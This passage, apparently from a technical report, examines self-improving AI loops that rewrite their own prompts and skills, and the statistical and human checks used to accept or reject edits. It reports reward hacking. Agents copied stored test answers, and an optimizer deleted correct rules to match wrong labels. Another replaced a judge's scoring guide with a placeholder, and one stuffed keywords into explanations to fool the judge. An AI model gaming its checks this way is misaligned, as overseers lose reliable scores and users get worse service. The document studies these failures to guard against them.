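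An edit can also improve how an agent handles the requests it was written for but worsen how it handles others. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* that adapting to new kinds of tasks can progressively weaken an agent's existing abilities. They found this in agents that edit their workflows, skills or memory and in agents that retrain their models. If the shop's gate tests each edit only on this month's emails, edits for holiday returns could slowly undo what the assistant had learned about warranties.

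### What repeated rewriting removes

In some systems, the proposer rewrites the whole text each round instead of adding to it. A rewrite can drop a useful instruction, and this kind of edit is easy to overlook.

In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models to improve skills written by experts. Each model received a skill and a one-sentence topic, looked for problems in the skill and revised it. It then repeated the process on its own revision, for 30 rounds, with no tasks, results or verdicts to guide it. Agents built on the same model then used the skills on tasks with automatic checks.

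On SkillsBench, a set of 87 multi-step tasks in fields such as finance and software, the average pass rate was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite, 10.9 points lower after five and 14.6 points lower after 30. Every agent scored 10.3 to 23.0 points lower with the final version than with the expert's. On logic questions, average accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as when the models were given no skill. On medical calculations, it fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% they achieved without one.

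The loss on SkillsBench kept growing over the rounds, but more and more slowly. About half of it came in the first round, and the last 25 rounds added less than four points.

To find out what the rewrites removed, Guo and colleagues asked each model to write ten skills from the topic alone. They split the expert's text into items, such as list entries and blocks of code, and counted how many of the ten self-written skills contained each item. After 30 rounds, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten remained, compared with 23.1% of the items that appeared in none. They used a language model to judge which items had survived, and found a similar gap when they repeated part of this work with a second model.

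The rewrites mostly kept what the model would have written anyway and lost what only the expert knew. When Guo and colleagues restored the expert-only items, the agents regained most of their lost pass rate on SkillsBench. Restoring the other lost items recovered about half as much. This is good evidence that losing the expert-only items caused much of the decline.

For example, a shop's prompt might include an unusual rule that returned gifts earn only store credit. A model that tidies the prompt may soften this rule into a general promise of a refund. The next rewrite starts from the softened version, so it cannot recover the original rule.

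This experiment had no judge and no gate, which in the formula corresponds to accepting every proposal. It therefore shows the effect of unchecked proposals but doesn't measure selection errors. A good judge could have rejected the worst rewrites. However, a judge built on the same model might, like the proposer, treat the expert's unusual details as dispensable. This is a reasonable inference from the errors that writers and judges share, but Guo and colleagues didn't test it.

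### Edits that suit the judge

A proposer can learn what earns the judge's approval. In the machine learning experiments by Lin and colleagues, it did so through training that changed its weights. In a prompt-editing loop, the proposer's weights usually stay fixed, but it can still adapt if it reads the judge's earlier verdicts and objections.

Wahi identifies this risk in PROCTOR. When the reviewing model rejects an edit, the proposer receives the objections and may revise the edit, up to three attempts in all. It keeps the earlier objections in memory between attempts. Each revision can fix a real fault, but it can also make the edit more likely to pass review without making it better for the task. PROCTOR limits this effect by starting each new round with a proposer that has no memory of earlier rounds.

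Extra attempts weaken a gate even if the proposer learns nothing from the objections. Suppose the judge that accepts 70% of helpful drafts and 30% of harmful ones gives each draft three independent chances. It then accepts 97% of helpful drafts and 66% of harmful ones. With 20% helpful and 30% harmful drafts, the expected change per round drops from +0.05 to about zero. If the proposer also learns how to phrase harmful edits so that they pass, the result will be worse.

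A loop can also adapt to errors in its labels. In one of Wahi's compliance suites, human reviewers had labeled whether each contract clause broke a rule, but the software that loaded their labels reversed some of them. The optimizer then deleted correct rules from the prompt to match a wrong label.

When a test suite is small, one wrong label can be enough to get a correct rule deleted. Suppose a suite has 17 cases, about the size of several of Wahi's, and one has the wrong label. A prompt with all the right rules passes 16. If no other case depends on the rule that the wrong label contradicts, deleting that rule raises the score to 17. The gate accepts the edit, and the perfect score makes the team less likely to look for a problem. In other runs, agents raised their scores by reading answers they weren't supposed to see.

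Wahi argues that a loop drifts towards its evaluator's errors, because an edit that exploits an error scores higher than one that doesn't, and so survives. Random mistakes in individual verdicts would partly cancel out over many rounds. The reported cases show that such drift can happen, but not how often.

PROCTOR also keeps some harmful edits by chance. It accepts a new prompt if the pass rate on the training cases doesn't fall. An edit that breaks one request in 50 will break none of 17 test cases about 71% of the time. Many such small harms could accumulate without ever lowering the measured score.

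### When an edit changes the judge or the proposer

The loops described so far keep the judge fixed while the system around it changes. Some loops also edit the judge, usually to make its scores agree better with those of experts.

In an early prototype, Wahi had an optimizer rewrite the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. One candidate replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. With nothing to grade against, the judge wrote prose without scores, which the testing software couldn't read, so it entered a default score of 3 for everything. Experts' scores were closer to a constant 3 than to the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate accepted the placeholder as the best version.

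In this case a gate approved an edit that destroyed the judge. A simple inference is that in later rounds such a judge would give every prompt the same score, so a gate that accepts ties would adopt whatever the proposer wrote.

Smaller changes could also reinforce themselves. Suppose a loop edits both the shop's prompt and its judge's scoring guide, and a bad change to the guide raises the judge's acceptance of harmful edits from 30% to 50%. If 20% of drafts are helpful and 30% are harmful, the expected change per round falls from +0.05 to −0.01. A more lenient judge is also more likely to accept further changes that make it more lenient. No study described here has tracked this process across rounds while measuring the true score.

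When a model rewrites the prompt it works under, its edits can change the proposer in the same way. GPT-4o did this for 101 rounds in Stroganov's run, but the run had no outside measure of quality, so it can't show whether the later versions were worse at proposing edits.

### Loops that kept improving

*Ratchet* is the best evidence that long loops don't always get worse. With Claude Opus 4.7 in every role, the system's pass rate on 40 held-out programming tasks averaged 58.4% over the last ten of 100 rounds, up from 25.8% in the first round. Across three runs, the average gain from the first ten rounds to the last ten was 32.8 points. The control that never used its skills gained 0.2 points, so repeated testing can't explain the result.

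The gain depended heavily on how the system wrote and chose skills. It fell to 18.7 points without a standing guide on how to write them, and to 7.7 points when the system always used the skill that looked most similar to the task instead of letting the model decline to use one. A short test on a second programming benchmark also showed improvement, with a best gain of 22 points over 20 rounds, though reporting a run's best round tends to overstate the improvement.

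In both experiments, real test results decided which skills stayed. The critic, a language model, may often have been wrong about why a program failed, but its labels only helped decide what to write next. *Ratchet* is therefore evidence that a loop can tolerate a fallible model proposing skills when its results come from exact tests, but not that it can tolerate one deciding which skills stay.

UPA, which chooses prompts with a judge alone, provides some evidence on that point. Its prompts still outperformed the starting prompt after 100 steps of search. But UPA compares its finalists directly at the end, so an earlier wrong verdict needn't affect the final choice. The published result also gives only the final prompt's accuracy, so it doesn't show whether accuracy was still rising or had begun to fall. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026)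 observes that researchers in this field typically report their methods as wins on a single benchmark.

Judges may also be better at comparing the results of a long process than at judging single steps. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, a judge scored finished skill documents without seeing test results. It was instructed not to reward length or polish, and to cap the score of any document that presented details of particular tasks as general rules. In 108 of 126 pairs (86%), the document it scored higher also did better on the tests.

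That figure is higher than most of the results for individual edits, as we might expect for several reasons. Finished documents can differ more than two versions one edit apart. The study also used the same documents in multiple pairs. If the six domains had equal numbers of pairs, each had only seven documents, and one very poor document would supply six easy comparisons. The judge's scores also didn't affect which edits the system adopted, so the documents had not been optimized for those scores.

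### How rollback limits the damage

Rolling back to an earlier version stops errors from accumulating without limit. Ren and colleagues describe an early example, the success-story algorithm, which Jürgen Schmidhuber and others developed in the 1990s. The algorithm undid a program's changes to itself when they didn't lead to a lasting increase in the rate of reward.

*Ratchet* saves its library every round. If the held-out pass rate is more than ten points below the best so far for five rounds in a row, the system restores the library from the best round. It requires five rounds because scores are noisy. In the control that never used its skills, an ordinary round was about 7 to 12 points below the best one, so a rule that reacted to a single bad round would often have triggered a rollback when nothing had gone wrong.

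Because of the delay and the ten-point margin, a system can also get worse before a rollback happens, and one that has lost eight points may never trigger one. A rollback discards the good edits made since the saved version along with the bad ones, and it restores the highest-scoring version, whose score was probably helped by luck. Using the held-out tasks to trigger rollbacks also makes them a slightly less independent test of the final system.

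PROCTOR rolls back less at a time. If an edit still fails after three attempts, PROCTOR restores the last prompt known to work and abandons the round. This protects the system from edits with visible faults, but any edit that passes, even a faulty one, becomes part of the version restored after later failures.

Rollback depends on a score that falls when the system gets worse. If the shop's judge approves refund promises that break the policy, the score may stay level or rise as those promises spread, and the shop will see no reason to restore the old prompt. The saved versions are useful only after something other than the judge, such as a customer complaint or a refund audit, reveals the problem.

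## Checks that limit the acceptance of bad edits

A rollback repairs damage after a system adopts a bad edit, whereas a stricter gate can reject the edit beforehand. The way to make a gate stricter with the least compute is to add rules that a program can check without calling a model. PROCTOR, Wahi's system for optimizing prompts, applies such rules before and after its judge evaluates an edit.

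### Fixed rules around the judge

An edit has to pass three stages:

1. A program checks the edit's form. The edit may add one example and change two instructions, or more if the diagnosis of the failures calls for restructuring. It may not tell the assistant to read files, browse or run commands. The edited prompt must still load correctly and ask for the same output format.
2. A judge reads the edit and looks for faults that a program can't find, such as a rule that fits only one test case.
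3. PROCTOR applies the edit, reruns the training cases and compares the new pass rate with the old one.

Wahi writes M(p) = 1 if edit p passes the program's checks and T(p) = 1 if the judge approves it. PROCTOR applies the edit to prompt S only if

M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1,

and keeps it only if

R(S + p) ≥ R(S),

where R is the measured pass rate. The judge can block an edit, but its approval can't save one that fails a fixed check or lowers the pass rate.

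Starting with the checks that use few tokens also saves money. In one run with 100 cases, diagnosing the failures, writing the edit and judging it took about 15,000 tokens, while running the cases took about 45 million.

Over about fifty iterations on ten test suites, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the assistant to read files or run commands | 3 |
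| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced a scoring guide with a placeholder | 1 |
| The assistant passed a test case that no honest answer could pass | 1 |

The six falls in pass rate are the most informative, because the judge had approved all six edits. One edit cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Running the cases revealed damage that the judge had missed when reading the edit.

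The checks may have stopped fewer than 13 bad edits. The two edits with too many examples may have been sound, because the proposer's instructions allowed three examples while the program allowed one. The placeholder edit destroyed a judge in an early prototype, and Wahi writes elsewhere in the paper that the gate accepted it and only a human audit caught it. Most suites were small, so some of the falls in pass rate may have been due to chance. Wahi doesn't report how many bad edits the checks accepted, so readers can't calculate a false-acceptance rate from the log.

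The impossible test case began as an accident, when one contract case required the assistant to flag a full stop as a serious violation. Assistants that scored 47 out of 47 had passed this case because they had found and copied the stored answers. Without access to those answers, one of these assistants scored 68.1%. Wahi now plants an impossible case in each suite and treats a perfect score as a sign of cheating. This check would miss an assistant that copied most answers but deliberately failed the planted case.

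### What a small test set can't settle

PROCTOR's last rule is only as reliable as the pass rates it compares. *Masked Erosion* (2026), a study of acceptance gates, calculates how often chance alone gets a new version accepted when it is identical to the old one. If their scores tie with probability π, a gate that requires a higher score accepts the new version with probability (1 − π)/2. PROCTOR's rule also accepts ties, which raises the probability to (1 + π)/2. With π = 0.2, the two gates accept a useless edit 40% and 60% of the time.

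A stricter rule splits the test cases in half and accepts an edit only if performance doesn't get worse on either half and improves on at least one. Even when the two versions are identical, the rule accepts the edit up to a third of the time.

PROCTOR also keeps some cases away from the proposer and raises a warning if the pass rate improves on the training cases but not on the held-out ones. Most of these held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case could move the result by 12 to 25 points. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain is a net improvement of two cases. Even if two cases improved and none got worse, that would happen by chance a quarter of the time if each was equally likely to improve or get worse. Wahi nevertheless considers such a close match between the training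 and held-out gains unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Why a 5% risk grows over fifty rounds

A statistical test can limit the risk of accepting an edit because of luck. One simple choice is the sign test, which ignores cases where both versions succeed or both fail. Let n₊ be the number of cases that only the new version solves, n₋ the number that only the old version solves, and M their sum. If the new version is no better, its chance of winning each of these M cases is at most one half. The test then computes

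p = P(at least n₊ heads in M tosses of a fair coin),

and the gate accepts the edit only if p is below a limit such as 5%.

Suppose the shop's refund sentence fixes four of 40 replies and spoils two. If it were equally likely to fix or spoil a reply, at least four of the six changes would be fixes 34% of the time, so the edit fails the gate. If the sentence's true rates are one reply fixed in ten and one spoiled in twenty, the shop needs about 370 emails for an 80% chance of accepting it.

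The 5% limit applies to one test. If the gate tests a useless edit in each of 50 rounds and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92.

On average, the gate will accept 2.5 of the 50 useless edits.

A simple correction divides the 5% among the rounds, so each test has a limit of 0.1%. If the two versions differ on 20 cases, the new one must then win 18 of them instead of 15. The shop would need about 920 emails instead of 370 to keep the same chance of accepting the refund sentence.

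This correction also assumes that the edits were not fitted to the test emails. If the proposer learns from the scores and the gate reuses the same emails, later edits can exploit quirks of those emails, and the 5% limit may no longer hold.

### REUSE: one test set for the whole run

Reusing a test set combines three problems. Choosing the best of several candidates favours lucky ones, testing over many rounds gives chance more opportunities, and feedback lets the proposer adapt to the test cases. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, present REUSE, a gate that limits all three with a single allowance for error:

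1. Before the run, the team draws n test cases and keeps them away from the proposer.
2. In each round, the proposer writes up to K candidates. It may learn from separate development data.
3. REUSE runs each candidate and the current version on the same n test cases and applies the sign test.
4. If several candidates pass, REUSE adopts the one with the largest measured gain.
5. The proposer learns only which candidate REUSE accepted, if any. It sees no scores and no individual results.

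In round t, after p earlier acceptances, each comparison receives an error allowance of

δ = α × 1/[t(t + 1)] × 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] ÷ [C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)],

where α is the allowance for the whole run and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in an acceptance. The allowance shrinks as rounds and acceptances accumulate.

The last part of the formula accounts for adaptation. Suppose the proposer writes two candidates, A and B, in the first round. It then learns only whether REUSE accepted A, B, or neither. Given that outcome, its next two candidates don't depend on the test cases, so REUSE needs to cover only six possible comparisons in the second round, two for each outcome. The same counting works for later rounds, although the number of possible histories grows quickly.

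REUSE divides δ between the sign test and a lower limit on the size of the improvement. Under its assumptions, with probability at least 1 − α, every accepted edit in the run really improves the tested score. The sum of the lower limits is also a guaranteed minimum for the total improvement.

This protection requires strong evidence. With α = 5%, eight candidates and half of δ assigned to the sign test, the limit for each test in the first round is about 0.08%. On 40 emails, the new prompt would have to fix at least 11 replies and spoil none. Sun and colleagues estimate the smallest improvement that the test can reliably detect as

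Δ_min = √(2dL / n), with L = ln(2/δ),

where d is the share of cases on which the versions differ. If they differ on 15% of 2,000 emails, this minimum is about 3.3 percentage points in round 1. By round 50, after three acceptances, it is about 7 points. A good edit worth five points would probably pass in the first round and fail in the fiftieth.

Other gates share this formula's weakness of having to demand more evidence over time. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of gates, a proposer can eventually force a false acceptance if the required evidence grows too slowly. Their proof uses a proposer that combines small real improvements with irrelevant features and notes which combinations pass. The irrelevant features in those combinations are more likely to suit the test cases by chance. The proposer then puts those features together in a final edit that scores well but has no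 real value.

### What REUSE prevented and what it refused

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on programs that predict forest types from data about plots of land. In each of 200 rounds, a small Qwen model proposed up to eight changes to a program's features, settings or type of statistical model. The table shows the results with 2,000 test cases. Sun and colleagues counted an acceptance as false if the edit did not improve performance on 50,000 separate examples.

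| Gate | Accepted edits per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Final gain on separate examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the highest score above the current one | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Limit each test's risk to 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Divide 5% evenly among all possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

About 19% of the simple gate's acceptances were false. REUSE had none, although it accepted only about a quarter as many edits. The simple gate accepted about 10.5 useful edits per run, compared with 3.2 for REUSE. This comparison doesn't give REUSE's false-rejection rate, because each gate's decisions changed which candidates the proposer wrote later.

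The simple gate and REUSE reached almost the same final gain, so the simple gate's false acceptances did little lasting damage here. Later improvements may have replaced or outweighed the bad edits. The experiment supports using REUSE to keep a trustworthy record of improvements, but it doesn't show that REUSE produces a better final system.

With 10,000 test cases, REUSE accepted 5.9 edits per run, still with no false acceptances, and both gates ended with a gain of 7.19 points. Such large test sets are practical when a small program makes each prediction. Testing edits to a prompt for 200 rounds, with eight candidates per round and 2,000 emails per candidate, would require 3.2 million replies, each with a label or a verdict.

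### Tests that can stop early

A team could generate fewer replies by testing emails one at a time and stopping once the result is clear. An ordinary statistical test doesn't allow this, because each additional check is another chance for a useless edit to pass by luck. For example, a gate that stopped as soon as the new prompt was ahead would eventually accept almost every useless edit that sometimes changes a result.

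An anytime-valid test limits the chance of accepting an edit that is no improvement, however often the gate checks the result. One version works like a series of bets. The gate starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets part of it that the new prompt will win the next case on which the old and new prompts differ. If the new prompt is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. To limit that chance to 5%, the gate accepts the edit only when the money reaches 20.

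For the refund sentence, which fixes 10% of replies and spoils 5%, the best fixed bet is a third of the money. With that bet, the total would reach 20 after about 350 emails on average. If the sentence spoiled only 1% of replies, a larger bet would reach 20 after only about 70 emails. The test therefore finishes sooner for clear improvements, while doubtful ones use up the test set.

*PACE* (2026) applies an anytime-valid test to each edit separately. Its 5% limit on false acceptances covers each decision rather than the whole run, so the risk of at least one false acceptance still grows over many rounds. The paper argues that its experiments didn't need a further correction. One version with such a correction was so strict that it sometimes missed the real improvement.

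*SGM* (2025), short for Statistical Gödel Machine, limits the probability of accepting even one non-improving edit during a run by giving each decision a share of a fixed total error allowance. According to the study, evaluating a gate also requires knowing how harmful its errors are, how many useful edits it accepts and how many resources it takes to gather the evidence.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on this idea for agents that edit their own prompts, tools and limits:

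1. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks with matching random seeds.
2. The gate computes a lower limit for the new version's gain.
3. It subtracts a correction because adopting an edit can change the conditions in which the agent later works.
4. It accepts the edit only if the result is no lower than a small permitted loss.
5. The next edit receives a smaller error allowance.

The allowance for the k-th edit is

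δ_k = δ₀ / [Z × k × log²(k + 1)],

where δ₀ is the total allowance and Z makes the shares add up to it. With δ₀ = 5%, the first edit receives about 3.1%, the tenth 0.026% and the fiftieth 0.0019%. The team doesn't have to decide in advance how many rounds to run, but late edits need far stronger evidence than early ones.

Sengupta acknowledges that the gate may reject edits indefinitely, and that the complete method has not been proven safe even though its statistical parts are established. The live software-engineering tests didn't include the gate because it took too long, so their results don't show how well it works.

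### TRUST: limiting the share of harmful edits

Preventing every false acceptance may be too strict if a few small mistakes do little damage. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose TRUST, which instead limits the expected share of harmful edits among those that the system accepts. They call this share the false evolution rate:

FER = E[F / max(R, 1)],

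where R is the number of accepted edits and F is the number of those that lower the true average of the tested score by at least a chosen tolerance ε. One round works as follows:

1. A language model reads the proposed edit and the history, then decides whether the edit deserves more or less than the usual share of the remaining error budget.
2. TRUST sets the error allowance to α_t = ρ_t × B_t × (R + 1), up to a fixed maximum. Here B_t is the remaining budget, ρ_t is the share spent in this round and R is the number of earlier acceptances.
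3. TRUST draws validation cases one at a time and compares the old and new versions.
4. It updates an evidence score M, which starts at 1. It accepts the edit if M reaches 1/α_t and keeps the old version if the cases run out first.
5. It subtracts α_t / (R + 1) from the budget.

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues used a budget of 30% over 30 rounds. Unless the language model adjusts it or the fixed maximum is lower, the allowance for the first edit is 1%, so the edit's evidence score must reach 100. After four acceptances, the allowance is 5%, and a score of 20 is enough. TRUST can lower the required score as it accepts more edits because each mistake then makes up a smaller share of the accepted edits.

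Each comparison multiplies the evidence score by

1 + η × (Y − u) / u.

Y is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, with values in between for partial scores. η sets the size of the bet. For a case that the gate hasn't used before, u = (1 − ε)/2. If the case may be a repeat, TRUST raises u by β times the probability of a repeat, so that a good result counts for less.

With the tolerance ε = 0.10 that Gao and colleagues used, u is 0.45 for a new case, so a tie counts slightly in the edit's favour. If η = 0.5, an edit that changes nothing passes a required score of 100 after 86 ties. This is consistent with TRUST's purpose of keeping out edits that lose ten points or more, but under its guarantee the system can still adopt many edits that bring no improvement.

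The experiment covered question answering, reading comprehension and programming, with two models for each task and five runs per combination of task and model. The gates used at most 200 validation cases with known answers, and results were measured on 300 separate cases. The table shows averages across the six combinations. It includes two versions of SGM, which use different statistical bounds.

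| Gate | Accepted edits that brought no gain | Improving candidates accepted | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 points |
| SGM with a Hoeffding bound | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 points |
| SGM with a Bernstein bound | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 points |

SGM had a low error rate, but one version accepted only three edits across all its runs and the other accepted none. TRUST rejected about six of every seven candidates that were improvements, yet it still had the highest average gain. The proposer probably repeated good ideas after a rejection, and a few large improvements may have accounted for most of the gain.

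TRUST's lead of 1.2 points over the simplest gate could be due to chance, and the simplest gate finished higher in two of the six combinations. The difference in stability is clearer, as the largest drop from an earlier score averaged 5.0 points with the simplest gate and less than 0.1 points with TRUST.

The experimental error rate was also much lower than the formal guarantee allows. With their settings, Gao and colleagues guarantee only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted edits lose at least ten points. This guarantee assumes that β is large enough to correct for the reuse of validation cases, and they offer no way to find the right value from the data. In one combination, the share of accepted edits that brought no gain fell from 23.3% without the correction to 10% at β = 0.01 and to zero at β = 0.03.

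The language model in TRUST has a safer role than a judge that makes the final decision. If it overrates an edit, it uses more of the error budget, but the edit must still pass the test and the overall error limit stays the same. With its advice, the final score rose from 43.8% to 44.9% in one combination, but the difference could be due to chance.

### What these guarantees certify

In all of these methods, the guarantee applies only to the score that the gate tests. Sun and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used known answers to determine that score in their experiments. If a judge supplies the score instead, the same test can certify only that the judge will approve more of the system's outputs, not that the outputs are better by any other standard.

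Suppose an edit makes the shop's replies sound confident without making them more accurate. On 2,000 emails, the judge newly approves 300 replies and stops approving 100. These results would pass REUSE's sign test even in round 50, when the test's limit is below one in 100 trillion. The judge's approval rate has almost certainly improved, but the customers gain nothing from it.

Wahi describes a similar case, in which one judge checked whether an assistant's explanations matched those of human reviewers but gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimizer wrapped every explanation in standard phrases that contained those keywords. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the assistant became no more precise at finding faults. Under a statistical test, so large a change would probably have counted as strong evidence for the edit.

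If a judge approves right answers more often than wrong ones, and each rate is the same for both prompts, its errors only make real improvements harder to detect. The guarantee is not evidence of real progress when the edit changes how the judge errs, as in these two cases. The swap rule removes position bias, and a judge built on a different model may remove other biases, but neither makes the judge's standard the same as the designers'.

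The guarantee also applies only to average performance on the kinds of request in the test set. The shop could test warranty replies separately, but each additional test needs its own share of the error allowance.

### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

Statistical tests deal with uncertainty from a limited sample. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether an automatic gate could be perfect if there were no sampling error. They model each version of a system as a computer program. A gate is sound if it never accepts a change that fails to improve the true score, and complete if it accepts every change that does.

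A gate can be sound simply by refusing everything, or complete simply by accepting everything. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate that always finishes with an answer can be both sound and complete for all possible programs.

The proof gives a program a score of 1 if it eventually outputs 1 and a score of 0 otherwise. The current program outputs 0. Now consider a new program that contains the gate and runs it on itself:

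- If the gate accepts the new program, the program outputs 0. It is no better than the current one, so the gate has made a false acceptance.
- If the gate refuses the new program, the program outputs 1. It is an improvement, so the gate has made a false rejection.

The gate is wrong in both cases. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

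A gate has an easier task if it only has to return one improvement from the proposer's list whenever the list contains one, but it meets the same obstacle. Moser and colleagues show that a list can contain a program that does well exactly when the gate doesn't choose it. Adding randomness doesn't help if the gate's error rate must stay below one third for every possible pair of programs, because an ordinary program could work through all the random outcomes and calculate the more likely answer. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to write a program that defeats it, but that program still exists.

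A perfect gate becomes possible for a narrower goal when running time and the number of proposals are limited. Suppose each program has at most T steps to produce its answer, and the gate considers at most B proposals and limits the time the proposer may spend writing each one. The gate can then run every proposal up to its limit and return one that beats the current program. A program that tries to run the gate inside itself scores 0 because the gate takes more than T steps, so the contradiction no longer arises.

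This gate is perfectly accurate only for the time-limited score, which counts a correct answer as a failure if it arrives after T steps. Over repeated rounds, this can lead the gate to make wrong decisions about edits.

### How perfect decisions can make a system worse

Moser and colleagues construct a series of edits that improves the time-limited score while lowering the true score. With six tasks, the starting version solves all of them, but always too slowly for the test. Each edit makes the system solve one task quickly and another task wrongly:

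| Version | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After edit 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After edit 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After edit 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three edits because each raises the measured score, but together they halve the system's true score. The loss occurs without random error, a program that refers to itself or a proposer that tries to deceive the gate. Repeating the same test wouldn't reveal the loss, but a longer time limit would.

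A loop that edits prompts could drift toward worse prompts if its test misses delayed effects. For example, a model that judges a shop's customer service replies may approve a short reply that leaves out the return address, and the customer may write again two days later to ask for it. If the test ends with the first reply, each further cut can look like an improvement while the shop's total work rises.

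Evidence of how often gates fail in practice has to come from tests of real gates. The impossibility theorems require a gate to handle every possible program, including one written specifically to contradict it. They prove that at least one troublesome case exists, but not that a proposer would ever write it, so a gate could still be right on nearly all the edits it receives. The proof also doesn't apply to the measured scores of most prompt loops, because these loops have time limits and finite lists of proposals. The drift example applies more directly, but it too shows only that such a sequence of edits can exist.

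### Fresh cases, larger tests and human review

A team can supplement its usual gate with fresh cases, occasional larger tests or human review. The estimates below of what each check requires are based on the refund sentence, an edit that fixes 10% of replies and spoils 5%. They assume that the team wants an 80% chance of accepting such an edit.

| Check | Cost in the shop | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
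| Fresh labelled emails for each of 50 rounds | About 46,000 emails, with a total false-acceptance risk of 5% | Wrong labels and missing kinds of request |
| Occasional comparison with an older version | A few hundred emails for a large accumulated loss | Damage between comparisons |
| A person compares the two replies to 370 emails | About six hours at one minute per pair | Human errors and limited time |

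The proposer can't adapt its edits to fresh cases, because they are drawn after it writes each edit. Fresh cases still need a correction for repeated testing, which is why each round takes about 920 emails. REUSE would need a single set of about 4,400 emails to give the same edit an 80% chance of being accepted in round 50, after three acceptances and with eight candidates per round. It saves labels by limiting what the proposer learns. However, if the same biased judge labels the fresh emails, drawing new ones doesn't remove the bias.

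Occasional larger tests are better at finding slow decline. Suppose each of ten adopted edits spoils 2% of replies and improves 1%. A test at the 5% level would need about 1,850 emails for an 80% chance of detecting the harm from a single edit. If the effects add up, comparing the current prompt with the version from ten edits earlier would need about 180, because the difference is ten times as large. Sun and colleagues also note that one direct comparison with the starting version can give a tighter estimate of total progress than adding up a cautious estimate for every edit.

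Moser and colleagues recommend keeping each round's test short and occasionally running one with a longer time limit. In their six-task example, a longer test would show that the first edit had already reduced the number of correct answers. But a harmful version may stay in use until the next longer test, and the proposer might learn when those tests occur. How much damage an adaptive proposer could do between them is an open question.

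A larger test must also measure something that the ordinary gate misses. Testing on more emails reveals small losses, longer runs reveal delayed losses, and labels from outside the self-improvement loop reveal a judge's bias.

Human review can supply an outside standard. A person who knows the shop's policy may notice that a confident reply promises the wrong refund. Moser and colleagues' theorems cover only fully automatic procedures, so they don't apply to a gate that includes human review, but this doesn't show that people make good decisions. Wahi reports that a human audit caught the placeholder scoring guide, but gives no count of the bad edits people missed.

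Like a model judge, a person can't see an edit's effects by reading it. The shop's staff should therefore compare unlabeled replies from the old and new prompts and check the facts that matter most to customers.

A strict automatic gate can make this work manageable by reducing the number of edits that people have to review. In the experiment with 2,000 test cases, REUSE accepted about three edits per run of 200 rounds. If the shop's gate were equally selective, comparing 370 pairs of replies for each accepted edit would take about 20 hours per run. Reviewers who see only accepted edits can stop false acceptances, but they can't recover good edits that the gate rejected.
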